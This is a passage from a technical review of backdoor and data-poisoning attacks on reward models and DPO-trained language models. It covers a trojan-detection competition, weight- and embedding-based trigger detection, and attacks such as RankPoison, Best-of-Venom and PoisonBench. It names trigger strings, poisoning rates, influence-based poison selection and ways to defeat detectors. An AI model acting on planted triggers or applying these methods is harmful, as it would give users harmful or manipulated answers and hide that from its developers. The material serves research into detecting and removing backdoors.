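The table gives the mean reward on 500 validation questions with no suffix, with the planted suffix, and with random suffixes (averaged over five). The last three columns are calculated from the first three.

| Planted string | No suffix | Planted | Random | Drop, planted | Drop, random | Random as share of planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.78 | −12.09 | −0.50 | 14.87 | 3.28 | 22% |
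| Digits and punctuation | 2.56 | −6.12 | 2.38 | 8.68 | 0.18 | 2% |
| SpyL4bb | 2.00 | −5.62 | 0.59 | 7.62 | 1.41 | 19% |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.33 | −5.11 | 0.80 | 8.44 | 2.53 | 30% |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.88 | −7.44 | 0.93 | 9.32 | 0.95 | 10% |

All five planted strings had a large effect, and in every model most of it was specific to the planted string. Subtracting the drop caused by random suffixes changes the ranking, moving ILoveAppleJuice from the fourth-largest drop to the smallest (5.91).

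The drops are easier to interpret than most reward differences. One reward model scored all five chat models, so the drops share a scale. Each drop is in effect an average margin between the plain and triggered answers to the same question, so the constant that pairwise training leaves undetermined for each prompt cancels out.

That also limits what the larger margins mean. By the Bradley–Terry formula, even the smallest of the five margins, 7.62, gives the plain answer a 99.95 percent chance of winning. Beyond that point, human comparisons give a reward model almost no information about how much further apart two answers are. The margins therefore don't show that CalatheaOrnata made its model twice as harmful as SpyL4bb did. The averages also don't show how many answers were harmful.

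One team submitted the same string, "handsome_chenjinhao", for all five models, which accidentally provided another control. On the competition's test questions, the string lowered the reward of the CalatheaOrnata model by 6.6 points and that of the ILoveAppleJuice model by 2.9, but it lowered the rewards of the other three by 1.0 or less. The random suffixes also lowered the rewards of those first two models most.

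According to the winning entry, both models often answered unsafe requests with nearly the same refusal. They also had the highest rewards without a suffix. This may explain their sensitivity, since a stock refusal earns a high reward and an odd suffix that merely disrupts it can lower the reward a lot. It is unclear whether poisoning made the models this fragile, because the organizers did not test random suffixes on an unpoisoned chat model.

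### One string, one training run

Each string appears in only one model, so the table isn't a reliable ranking of strings. The winning team, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), report in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* that the five models were also trained on different random subsets of the data. The string, the data and the randomness in training all varied between models, so any of them could have produced the differences.

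The models differed even without their triggers, with mean rewards ranging from 1.88 to 3.33 when no suffix was added. The CalatheaOrnata run may have happened to produce a model that any strange suffix could disrupt. Or training on a long, unusual compound may have taught the model to react to other unusual compounds, in which case the string is responsible. One run is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

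Training several models on each string would help separate the effect of the string from the variation between training runs. The five strings also differ in length, readability and characters all at once, so finding out which property matters would require pairs of strings that differ in only one respect.

The scores also vary between evaluations. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) reports rewards for the same chat models from the same reward model. With their triggers, the model with the digit string scored −12.9 and the GlobalWarmingIsReal! model −10.1. In the competition, both had scored between −6 and −8, and the GlobalWarmingIsReal! model had the lower score. The scores for SpyL4bb (−6.95) and ILoveAppleJuice (−4.59) changed much less. Nobody had retrained the models in between, so the differences must come from the evaluation,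 perhaps from the test questions, the sampling settings or the way the string was split into tokens. ILoveAppleJuice had the least negative triggered score both times, but the evidence for any other ranking of the strings is weak.

### What the search found

Twelve teams entered the competition. For each model they had to submit a suffix of 5 to 15 tokens that lowered the mean reward as far as possible, and they could use the clean reward model to test candidates. The organizers then scored the submissions on about 2,300 private questions. These are the results for the three prize-winning entries:

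| Planted string | No suffix | Planted | TML (first) | Krystof Mitka (second) | Cod (third) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 | −6.1 |
| Digits and punctuation | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 | −5.1 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 | −4.8 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 | −4.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 12.0 | −37.7 | −33.4 | −29.7 | −20.4 |

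TML's strings produced 91 percent of the planted strings' drop from the total without a suffix, and Mitka's produced 84 percent. Mitka recovered ILoveAppleJuice exactly and missed only the exclamation mark in GlobalWarmingIsReal!, which made the drop 0.2 points smaller.

Partial matches also worked well. TML's "GlobalactlyidesIsReal" has nonsense in place of "Warming", yet it produced 91 percent of the planted string's drop. Souly and colleagues had found that strings resembling a trigger rarely activated the backdoor in their models. The two results are compatible because a search is meant to find the few variants that do work.

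No team came close to finding CalatheaOrnata's trigger. Seven teams lowered that model's reward to between −4.5 and −7.0 with strings that share no obvious piece with the trigger. The model's general sensitivity to odd suffixes allowed a drop of up to 9.7 points, and the trigger lowered the reward by another 5.

For the ILoveAppleJuice model, TML found a string that worked better than the planted one, scoring −7.1 against −5.2, though the two share no tokens. Rando and colleagues count this as the only such case, but their leaderboard shows another, a string from a lower-placed team that scored −6.0. TML calculated which tokens would make the stock refusal less likely, then searched among them for the suffix with the lowest reward. An attacker would use the same method to look for an ordinary jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training without any poisoning. An auditor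 who finds a string that makes a model misbehave therefore still has to work out whether anyone planted it.

### Telling planted strings from found ones

One possible test is to alter the string and see whether it still works. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) tried this on the competition's planted strings and the teams' submissions. They made small changes, such as changing the capitalization or adding a punctuation mark, and larger ones, such as adding "Reply in English" after the string. They then measured the change in average reward as a percentage of the original string's reward.

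Planted strings held up better in all five models. The larger changes moved the reward of CalatheaOrnata by 7 percent, against an average of 136 percent for strings that teams had found for the same model. The weakest case was ILoveAppleJuice, at 73 percent against 141. As a score for picking out planted strings, stability reached an AUC of 0.90 with the larger changes and 0.84 with the small ones. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen planted string gets a higher score than a randomly chosen found one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

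Those figures come from only five planted strings, and percentages make strong strings look more stable. A one-point rise in reward is an 8 percent change for a string that started at −12 but a 100 percent change for one that started at −1. Planted strings may therefore seem stable partly because they are strong. A fairer measure would divide each change by the amount the string originally lowered the reward, compared with the model's reward without a suffix.

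Found strings could also help a developer remove a backdoor by standing in for the unknown trigger during retraining. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* tests this with Cod's strings. Retraining with DPO alone raised SpyL4bb's triggered reward from −6.95 to −1.27, and adding Cod's string to the prompts raised it to 0.59. For the digit string, the reward rose from −12.9 to −8.7 without the stand-in and to −4.2 with it. For the other three models the stand-ins made little or no difference, and with CalatheaOrnata the reward stayed near −12.7 either way. Two of those three stand-ins had lowered their models' rewards considerably in the competition, so they may have worked through a different mechanism from the planted trigger, and retraining could remove their effect without removing the backdoor.

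The method in the paper's title worked better. During DPO, it also disturbs the model's internal activations in whatever way makes harmful answers most likely, so the model learns to resist harmful behaviour without needing the trigger. Combined with Cod's strings, it raised all five triggered rewards above zero.

### Why sibling models expose a trigger

The two best teams narrowed their searches by comparing the five models with one another. A language model stores a vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. LLaMA-2 has about 32,000 embeddings of 4,096 numbers each. Training adjusts a token's embedding when that token occurs in the training text. When a trigger appears in a quarter of the prompts, training therefore adjusts the embeddings of its tokens far more than it would with ordinary data.

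All five competition models started from the same embeddings and trained on the same kind of dialogue. The embeddings of common words changed in similar ways in every model, so two models' embeddings differ most for tokens that were frequent in only one model's training data, including the tokens in its trigger.

TML compared each model with its four siblings and listed the 1,000 tokens that differed most in each comparison. Tokens on all four lists became candidates, which left between 33 and 62 for four of the five models. The whole vocabulary allows 3 × 10²² five-token strings, but 50 candidates allow only about 300 million, which is few enough for a random search guided by the reward model.

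For the CalatheaOrnata model, 480 tokens survived. The most natural explanation is that many of its embeddings had moved further than the other models' had, so the same tokens ranked highest in every comparison. If so, this model's training run was unusual in much more than its trigger, which is another reason not to attribute the model's exceptional drop to the string.

Mitka instead averaged each token's distance from the other four models. For GlobalWarmingIsReal!, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out clearly. The organizers had announced that some triggers were readable English, and Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" completed the phrase.

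Rando and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor is unlikely to have such sibling models. These models would need to share the suspect model's starting point and most of its training data, but contain different triggers or none. A company that downloads a model usually has only that model and perhaps the base model it came from.

The base model alone is a much poorer reference. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested the embedding comparison on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, which Alibaba released in February 2026. They ranked about 72,600 tokens by how far fine-tuning had moved their embeddings. For three fixed-string triggers, the highest-ranked token from the trigger came 284th, 2,103rd and 8,106th. The comparison cannot work when fine-tuning leaves the embeddings unchanged, as LoRA usually does.

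A word can also rank high without triggering a backdoor. For each backdoored model, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. When the trigger was any mention of classical music, a word for that topic ranked 40th in the backdoored model and 3rd in the control. Embeddings reflect which tokens were frequent in training, whether or not those tokens trigger anything. The competition didn't have this problem because the planted string was the main systematic difference between the models.

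Petrowitsch and colleagues also propose a method that examines each layer's input weights. With only the base model as a reference, it ranked a piece of the trigger first or second in four of six backdoored models. But it also ranked the trigger between first and third in the matching controls, so an auditor would still have to try each candidate on the suspect model to see whether its behaviour changes.

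### Reading a trigger from fine-tuned weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) replaces the siblings with models that an auditor could make. The method needs the base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it, which can be trained on tasks other than the suspect model's. It needs no poisoned examples and never runs the suspect model.

Suppose ΔW is the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a clean reference model. The base model supplies x(k), the vector that reaches this matrix when the input ends in token k. The length of the product,

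σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖,

measures how much fine-tuning changed the matrix's response to that token. On its own this is nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model affects some tokens more than others. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave values of σ with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own history:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of σ(k) over pairs of clean fine-tunes. The method calculates z at several points in the early layers, takes each token's highest value, and outputs the top token that consists of at least three letters. In a test on three triggers, it found all of them with this standardization and none without it.

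Khilar fixed the procedure and then tried it on new triggers, two-word phrases such as "Quartz ledger:", which made the models agree with a user's wrong answer about capital cities. The procedure found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models (eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium). It also succeeded on all six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar reports separately because they had learned the task poorly. Khilar froze the embeddings during fine-tuning, so the competition winners' comparison would have shown nothing.

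A recovered piece of a trigger phrase is useful even without the rest. In a test with six triggers, deleting the recovered piece from incoming prompts cut the attack success rate from 100 percent to an average of 5 percent.

Khilar also trained models on each trigger more than once, which the competition's organizers did not do. When an attacker froze the first six layers of SmolLM2 during training, the method missed only two of eight models, and both had the same trigger, "Pelican dossier:". Because the failure recurred in separate runs, it probably has more to do with the string than with chance.

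An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. In two models, adding a penalty on the trigger's σ to the training loss reduced recovery from 2 of 2 to 0 of 2, while the backdoor still worked every time. Freezing the first 13 layers and then filling them with noise or with changes copied from a clean model reduced recovery to 0 of 16. The noise did not weaken the backdoor.

The method would not have found every trigger in the competition either, because it outputs only tokens made of letters and one trigger was a string of digits and punctuation. The competition's models are also at least 14 times as large as any in Khilar's main test. Khilar cites a different detector, which classifies models from their weights and whose AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

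Both 2026 studies planted their backdoors by supervised fine-tuning rather than through a poisoned reward model, and the trigger was common in the training data. It appeared in 12.5 percent of Khilar's examples and in at least 20 percent of those Petrowitsch and colleagues used. The competition's rate of 25 percent also made traces of the trigger easier to find. Rando and colleagues leave open whether the teams' methods would still work at 5 percent, which was enough for SUDO.

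## Ordinary words, fixed sentences and question openings as triggers

Odd strings such as SUDO, or the "cf" in the early BadGPT demonstration by Shi and colleagues, stand out in a search of the training data. An attacker could avoid this by using a trigger that people write anyway. Researchers have tried stock phrases, the first word of a question and the format of the response, and all of these changed what a reward model preferred. However, the effect usually also appears where the attacker did not intend it.

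### A stock phrase in front of the response

In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) mostly study whether reward models notice when two similar questions need different answers. An appendix describes a backdoor experiment with two triggers, the word "GOOD!" and the sentence "THAT IS A GOOD QUESTION!" In 1 percent of the training data, they put the trigger in front of a response and labelled that response as preferred. They tried this on a small GPT-2 model and on LLaMA-7B, with four data sets covering questions and answers, translations, summaries and paraphrases. The table gives percentages averaged over the four data sets.

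| Reward model | Trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1B | None (unpoisoned) | 70.2 | |
| GPT-2, 0.1B | Word | 68.6 | 86.2 |
| GPT-2, 0.1B | Sentence | 68.1 | 89.2 |
| LLaMA, 7B | None (unpoisoned) | 75.3 | |
| LLaMA, 7B | Word | 74.6 | 85.5 |
| LLaMA, 7B | Sentence | 75.2 | 88.4 |

(Two of these averages, recalculated from the separate results, differ by half a point from the ones in the paper. The last clean accuracy also looks too high. It depends on one result five points above the unpoisoned model's, while the other three data sets show a loss of about two points.)

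Attack success is the share of pairs in which the rejected response wins when the trigger is placed in front of it. Without the trigger, the rejected response already wins in about 31 percent of pairs with GPT-2 and 25 percent with LLaMA. Allowing for those, the trigger must have flipped at least about 80 percent of the pairs that the models had ranked correctly. The sentence trigger did better than the word trigger in seven of eight comparisons, but only by about three percentage points on average. LLaMA, with 70 times as many parameters, was no more resistant than GPT-2.

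A reward model can learn an ordinary sentence as a trigger, but this is easier to learn than the SUDO attack because of where the trigger appears. SUDO goes into the prompt that both responses share (just before the tag that opens the assistant's turn, in the tests of *Preference Instability in Reward Models*), so the model has to learn to reverse its preference between them. Shen and colleagues' trigger appears in only one of the two responses, so the model only has to learn to give a higher score to the response that contains it.

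Users can't add the trigger themselves because it is in the response, which they don't write. The more likely danger is that a policy trained on these rewards would learn to open every answer by praising the question. Shen and colleagues did not train a policy on the poisoned models. They also do not report how the two phrases affect an unpoisoned reward model's scores, which may already be higher for responses that contain praise.

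### Questions that begin with "How"

*On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes RankPoison, an attack by an annotator who can only rank responses. Because the annotator cannot add a trigger, it has to be in the data already, and Wang, Wu and colleagues chose questions that begin with "How". The attacker wants longer answers, which cost more because providers charge by the token. The paper appeared at the ACL conference in 2024 as *RLHFPoison*.

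Wang and colleagues flipped 5 percent of the harmlessness labels in a public data set. They chose "How" questions on which the annotator had preferred the shorter response, kept the pairs whose two responses got similar scores from a clean reward model, and flipped those with the largest difference in length. Fewer than a quarter of the questions begin with "How", so more than a fifth of the labels on those questions were flipped. The rest were left unchanged, whereas in the SUDO data every comparison with the trigger was poisoned.

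They then trained a LLaMA-7B policy with PPO and compared it with one trained on the original labels:

| | "How", clean | "How", poisoned | Other, clean | Other, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model scores the longer response higher (%) | 32.9 | 64.8 | 43.6 | 44.3 |
| Reward model scores the safer response higher (%) | 71.0 | 60.2 | 69.7 | 70.1 |
| Policy's mean answer length (tokens) | 65.3 | 80.8 | 62.3 | 71.1 |
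| Policy's answer is longer than the clean policy's (%) | | 70.2 | | 54.4 |
| Policy's answer is harmful (%) | 1.9 | 2.6 | 8.5 | 14.3 |

The reward model's preference for longer answers nearly doubles on "How" questions and hardly changes on others. The policy's change is much less specific to the trigger. Its answers to other questions grew by an average of 8.8 tokens, more than half of the 15.6 tokens added to "How" questions. The 54.4 percent figure makes this growth easy to miss because it is close to the roughly 50 percent expected from two equally wordy policies. If a fifth of users' questions began with "How", about 70 percent of the extra tokens would go to questions without the trigger.

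The leakage must therefore arise mostly in policy training, plausibly because the policy writes all its answers with the same weights, and a tendency to write more spreads easily from one kind of question to another. Chance may also have contributed, because the table compares single training runs. In a control run, Wang and colleagues flipped randomly chosen labels on "How" questions where the preferred response was the shorter one. That reward model also came to favour longer answers to "How" questions (58.6 percent), but the policy trained with it wrote answers to them that were only 1.8 tokens longer than the clean policy's, and its other answers were a token shorter.

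The safety figures are more worrying than the length figures. On questions without the trigger, the share of the policy's answers that were harmful rose from 8.5 to 14.3 percent, although the reward model was as good as before at picking the safer response. On "How" questions, the reward model lost 11 points of safety accuracy, but the policy barely changed. A developer who tested only the reward model would have looked for the damage on "How" questions, when it was on the others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but don't explain it.

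### Clean examples can sharpen a trigger

An experiment on fine-tuned language models suggests that the surrounding clean data helped the reward model learn such a precise rule from such a common word. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used the name "Michael" as their trigger. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier work had shown that a model can pick up such traits from a copy of itself through unrelated data.

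A model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name. With these added, the fine-tuned model answered everyday questions in German 72 percent of the time when the prompt contained "Michael", and never when it didn't. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so longer training was not the cause.

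Their explanation is that the poisoned data always pairs the task with the name, so it doesn't show which of the two goes with German. Clean examples of the same task without the name show that German goes with the name. Unrelated instruction data did not have this effect on its own. In Wang and colleagues' data, the honest labels on more than three-quarters of the questions could have provided the same kind of contrast, but nobody has tested this in a reward model.

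Some ordinary phrases make better triggers than others, so contrast is not the whole explanation. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that when the trigger resembled part of a prompt template, the planted behaviour appeared on 94 to 95 percent of prompts with the trigger and 0 to 18 percent of prompts without it. When the trigger was a short medical phrase, the behaviour appeared on 28 or 29 percent of prompts without it.

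### Rewarding a name

Some attackers may not need a trigger in the prompt. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who wants a chatbot to praise or criticise a particular company or group whatever the user asks. They tested both praise and criticism for each of six names, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and Planned Parenthood. Their attacker can do more than an annotator and add whole comparisons, with responses that a language model has rewritten to mention the name.

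They added 2,000 comparisons to Anthropic's helpfulness data (4.6 percent) and 3,500 to a larger set from Reddit (1 percent). The reward models had 3 billion parameters. The table shows how often a response with the name beat the response that people had originally preferred, in percent:

| Data | Attitude to the name | Clean reward model | Poisoned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Positive | 30.5 | 95.2 |
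| Anthropic | Negative | 13.9 | 80.4 |
| Reddit | Positive | 62.1 | 91.2 |
| Reddit | Negative | 67.4 | 88.5 |

Accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about 72 percent throughout. The poisoned models had never seen this match-up, because the attacker had only paired responses containing the name with worse ones. On the Reddit data, though, the attack explains only part of the result in the last column. The clean model already favoured the rewritten responses, probably because a language model writes more polished text than the average Reddit user.

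Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained an 11-billion-parameter policy by best-of-n sampling. The policy wrote 32 responses to each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the top-ranked ones. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the rate of target mentions trended upward and reached at least 10 percent of prompts. After three rounds, 18 of 24 cases met that standard. For positive mentions, 10 of 12 cases reached 95 percent or more. Negative mentions were harder to instil, and five of those cases ended at 3 percent or below. These percentages count only the top-ranked response to each prompt, so a user who saw a single random response might see the name less often.

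The attack also poisoned the policy's fine-tuning data, which seems to have mattered. It succeeded whenever the fine-tuned policy already mentioned the name with the intended sentiment in more than 5.3 percent of its responses. When a clean reward model ranked the same policies' responses, it rarely chose one with the name unless most of the responses contained it. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore suggest taking the data for the two stages from different sources. Their results fit those of Sanderson and colleagues, who had to poison both stages to plant a backdoor in newer models.

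The drawback for the attacker is that a chatbot that mentions Coca-Cola in almost every answer will not stay in service for long. Baumgärtner and colleagues call the attack "over-aggressive" in such cases and suggest that an attacker might prefer to limit the mentions to certain prompts, which would amount to adding a trigger.

### Rewarding bold text and lists

A preference for a format attracts less attention. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, started with 71,600 comparisons and removed those with bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs of responses that differed only in format, labelled the formatted one as better, and trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B. They tested the models on 200 formatted responses, each paired with an unformatted copy. An unbiased model would choose the formatted version half the time.

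| Added pairs | Share of data | Bold wins (%) | List wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| About 100 | 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| About 250 | 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| About 500 | 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| About 1,000 | 1.40% | not tested | 79.5 |

About 100 pairs were enough to create a clear preference for lists, while bold text took several times as many. With 200 test pairs, differences of up to about seven points could be due to chance, so the first step for bold text is weak evidence of a preference.

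Policies trained on the biased rewards used the formats more. The increase was larger when the policy kept generating new responses for the reward model to score, as in PPO, than in a single round of DPO on responses collected beforehand. A policy can add bullet points much more easily than it can improve its reasoning, so it quickly learns to earn the bonus. Not all of the increase came from the added pairs. When Zhang and colleagues started from a chat model that already tended to use both formats, it used them more even after training with a reward model that hadn't been trained on the added pairs.

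An auditor would find this kind of tampering very hard to tell from an ordinary flaw. A reward model trained on the full, unaltered data chose bold text 89 percent of the time and lists 92.5 percent, more often than any of the deliberately biased models.

Deleting the suspicious data does not work well either. Removing every pair that contained bold text or a list eliminated 57 percent of the data, and the resulting reward model was worse at judging chat, safety and reasoning. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a model that learns separate scores for quality and format. It brought the preferences for bold text and lists close to 50 percent, with little or no loss of accuracy on most tests.

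### Rare strings and common features

An attacker who uses a rare string controls when the backdoor works and is most likely to be discovered through the training data. Using a common feature shifts that risk to the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues' attacker adds no unusual text to the data, only some questionable labels on close comparisons, and human labels always include many of those. But every user who asks a "How" question sets off the backdoor, and anyone who compares answer lengths by the first word of the question could find it.

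The best type of trigger depends on the attacker's aim. Someone who wants a chatbot to help with one harmful request needs the backdoor to work reliably for that request and gains nothing when it activates at other times. Someone who wants to run up costs or promote a product needs it to activate often, and may even welcome leakage to other prompts.

A developer's best defence also depends on the type of trigger. Searching the data can expose a rare string but not a flipped label on an unaltered question. To guard against flipped labels, the developer needs to know who supplied them. Shen and colleagues doubt that backdoors are feasible in practice because most institutions guard their data carefully. Baumgärtner and colleagues disagree because human comparisons are expensive to collect and many developers use public datasets instead.

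More recent attacks try to avoid repeating a fixed string without giving up control. *AdvBDGen* (Pathmanathan, Sehwag et al., 2025) reports triggers whose wording changes with each prompt, so no single phrase recurs in the data. In *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu et al., 2025), the trigger is an angry tone combined with a violent request, which a user could produce without knowing that a backdoor exists.

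## Models trained directly on preferences: reading a trigger in the implicit reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. If those comparisons are poisoned with a trigger that reverses a preference, training changes the policy's output probabilities when the trigger is present.

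### The reward inside a policy

DPO starts from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from every margin. What remains is the implicit reward,

r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where π is the policy in training and π₀, the reference model, is usually the fine-tuned model it started from. A response has a positive implicit reward if training has made it more likely, and a negative one if training has made it less likely. DPO puts these rewards into the same loss that a reward model uses, −log σ(r̂(x, a) − r̂(x, b)). No separate KL penalty is needed because, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the reference model in the loss already plays that part.

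Suppose a model can give only two responses to a harmful request, a refusal *a* and a harmful answer *b*. The reference model refuses 90 percent of the time, with or without the trigger, and β is 0.1.

| | P(*a*) | P(*b*) | Implicit reward of *a* | Implicit reward of *b* | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poisoned policy, plain prompt | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.010 | −0.230 | 0.240 |
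| Poisoned policy, with trigger | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.025 | 0.110 | −0.135 |

The trigger turns the margin negative, so the policy, when used as a reward model, scores the harmful answer above the refusal. It still refuses 70 percent of the time because its behaviour also depends on how likely each response was before training, and the implicit reward measures only how much training changed that likelihood. In this example, the harmful answer becomes more likely than the refusal only when the margin falls below −0.22.

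### Picking the comparisons that matter most

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025; first version 2024) applied the SUDO attack to DPO in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* They used the same harmlessness comparisons and tested three models of about 7 billion parameters each.

They poisoned either random comparisons or ones chosen for their influence. For the second group, they trained a policy on the clean data, computed its implicit margin on every comparison, and poisoned those with the largest margins, where the implicit reward most strongly matched the human label. After the poisoned policy had trained for five passes through the data, a clean reward model scored its responses to 200 test prompts. The table shows how much the trigger lowered the average score.

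| Poisoning rate | Llama 2, random | Llama 2, chosen | Mistral, random | Mistral, chosen | Gemma, random | Gemma, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.08 | not reported | not reported |
| 0.5% | 0.08 | 2.46 | 0.14 | 1.62 | −0.12 | 2.49 |
| 1% | 0.36 | 2.95 | 0.58 | 4.57 | 1.80 | 5.00 |
| 4% | 3.02 | 5.55 | 3.01 | 6.22 | 5.25 | 5.98 |
| 5% | 4.26 | 5.80 | 3.57 | 6.85 | 6.27 | 7.23 |

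The paper's main claim is that poisoning 0.5 percent of the data, or about 212 comparisons, is enough. The Llama 2 results support this best. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of responses from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.42 with 0.5 percent of comparisons chosen for poisoning and 3.43 with 4 percent picked at random. In Mistral and Gemma, the chosen 0.5 percent had only about half the effect of the random 4 percent. A safer claim is that a chosen 1 percent had at least roughly the effect of a random 4 percent in all three models. The smaller attack also needed more training, since after two passes instead of five, the drop at 0.5 percent was 0.78 for Llama 2 and 0.29 for Mistral.

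Pathmanathan and colleagues explain the advantage through the DPO gradient, which gives each comparison a weight of σ(−margin). The weight is near 1 when the policy gets the comparison badly wrong and near 0 when it already gets it right. Swapping the label on a confidently ranked pair therefore produces a large error. This can't be the whole explanation, because the policy equals the reference model at the start of training, so every margin is zero and every comparison has the same weight. The selected pairs probably also show a clearer contrast between a refusal and a harmful answer, which makes them easier to learn from.

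*DPOison-VL* (2026), which covers models that take images as well as text, accounts for the direction of the update by scoring each candidate on how much a training step on it would reduce the preference margin that the attacker wants to reverse. Pathmanathan and colleagues had also tried using direction, but they favoured comparisons whose gradient was close to the data set's average. Their method worked better than random selection but worse than selecting by the simple margin.

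### Is DPO more exposed than PPO?

The paper's abstract contrasts 0.5 percent poisoning for DPO with at least 4 percent for PPO, but these figures differ in how the poisoned examples were chosen as well as in the algorithm. With random poisoning, Pathmanathan and colleagues found that both methods became vulnerable at about 4 to 5 percent, in line with the SUDO threshold. They also trained policies with each method at 10 percent random poisoning and got similar results, so DPO itself was no weaker than PPO in these experiments.

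Pathmanathan and colleagues argue only that choosing which examples to poison helps against DPO and not against PPO. They suspect that PPO's two stages, first training a reward model and then a policy, make a targeted attack less effective, whereas DPO is ordinary supervised learning, so an attacker can work out which examples are influential. That is plausible, but the evidence on PPO is thin. Rando and Tramèr tested an "oracle" attacker that picked pairs with a large gap in harmfulness, and it gained no consistent advantage in single training runs. Pathmanathan and colleagues leave a practical way to find influential examples for PPO to future work, so PPO may seem resistant only because nobody has tried such a method.

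The attacker also needs far more access than an annotator has, because ranking the comparisons takes the full data set and a clean copy of the model under attack. A different model is sometimes a poor substitute. Llama 2's most influential comparisons hardly overlapped with Mistral's or Gemma's, though Mistral and Gemma shared 22 percent of their top 0.5 percent.

A trigger lets the attacker poison much less data. When Pathmanathan and colleagues swapped labels without adding a trigger, hoping to make the policy harmful on every prompt, they needed to poison about 25 percent of the data, even when they chose which examples to poison. Clean comparisons counteract such an attack on every prompt, but they don't counteract one that is limited to prompts containing the trigger.

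Removing the tenth of the data with the highest loss, a common filter, missed most of the poisoned comparisons because the trained model had learned them well. Removing the tenth with the lowest loss caught about 60 percent of the deliberately selected poison in a Mistral model, but it did poorly against random poison.

### PoisonBench: 22 models and many triggers

*PoisonBench* (2024; later version at ICML 2025) examines DPO more broadly. Its experiments cover 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and use clean fine-tuning data. The standard trigger is "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt.

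The benchmark has two attack goals. In content injection, the attacker wants the policy to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, and poisons 3 percent of Anthropic's comparisons (about 4,800) by using a language model to add a mention of the target to the preferred response. In alignment deterioration, the attacker wants answers that are less helpful, truthful or honest, or that follow instructions less well. The attacker targets one of these qualities and swaps the labels on 5 percent of the comparisons in UltraFeedback (about 3,100), which has separate scores for each quality. To make the swaps hard to notice, the attacker chooses pairs that are similar in overall quality but differ in the targeted one.

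The success of content injection varied widely between models. Averaged over the four names, the trigger raised the share of responses that mentioned the name by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9b and by 82 in Qwen-1.5-14b. Model size did not explain the difference. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In Llama-2, it fell from 67 points at 7 billion parameters to 12 at 13 billion. The larger Llama-2 model also mentioned Starbucks in about 16 percent of its responses even without the trigger.

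Alignment deterioration lowered helpfulness the most, by 21 to 58 points on a reward model's scale. It never lowered honesty by more than 12 points.

The benchmark's comparison of triggers complicates any ranking of models. The table shows how many percentage points each string added to mentions of Tesla.

| Trigger | Llama-3-8b | Qwen-1.5-14b |
|---|---|---|
| "What do you think?" | 5.6 | 64.8 |
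| "energy saving mode" | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| "take a nap" | 84.5 | 95.6 |
| "SUDO" | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| "think" | 56.8 | 87.7 |
| "please" | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| ":)" | 5.1 | 48.3 |
| Five dots | 20.6 | 1.9 |

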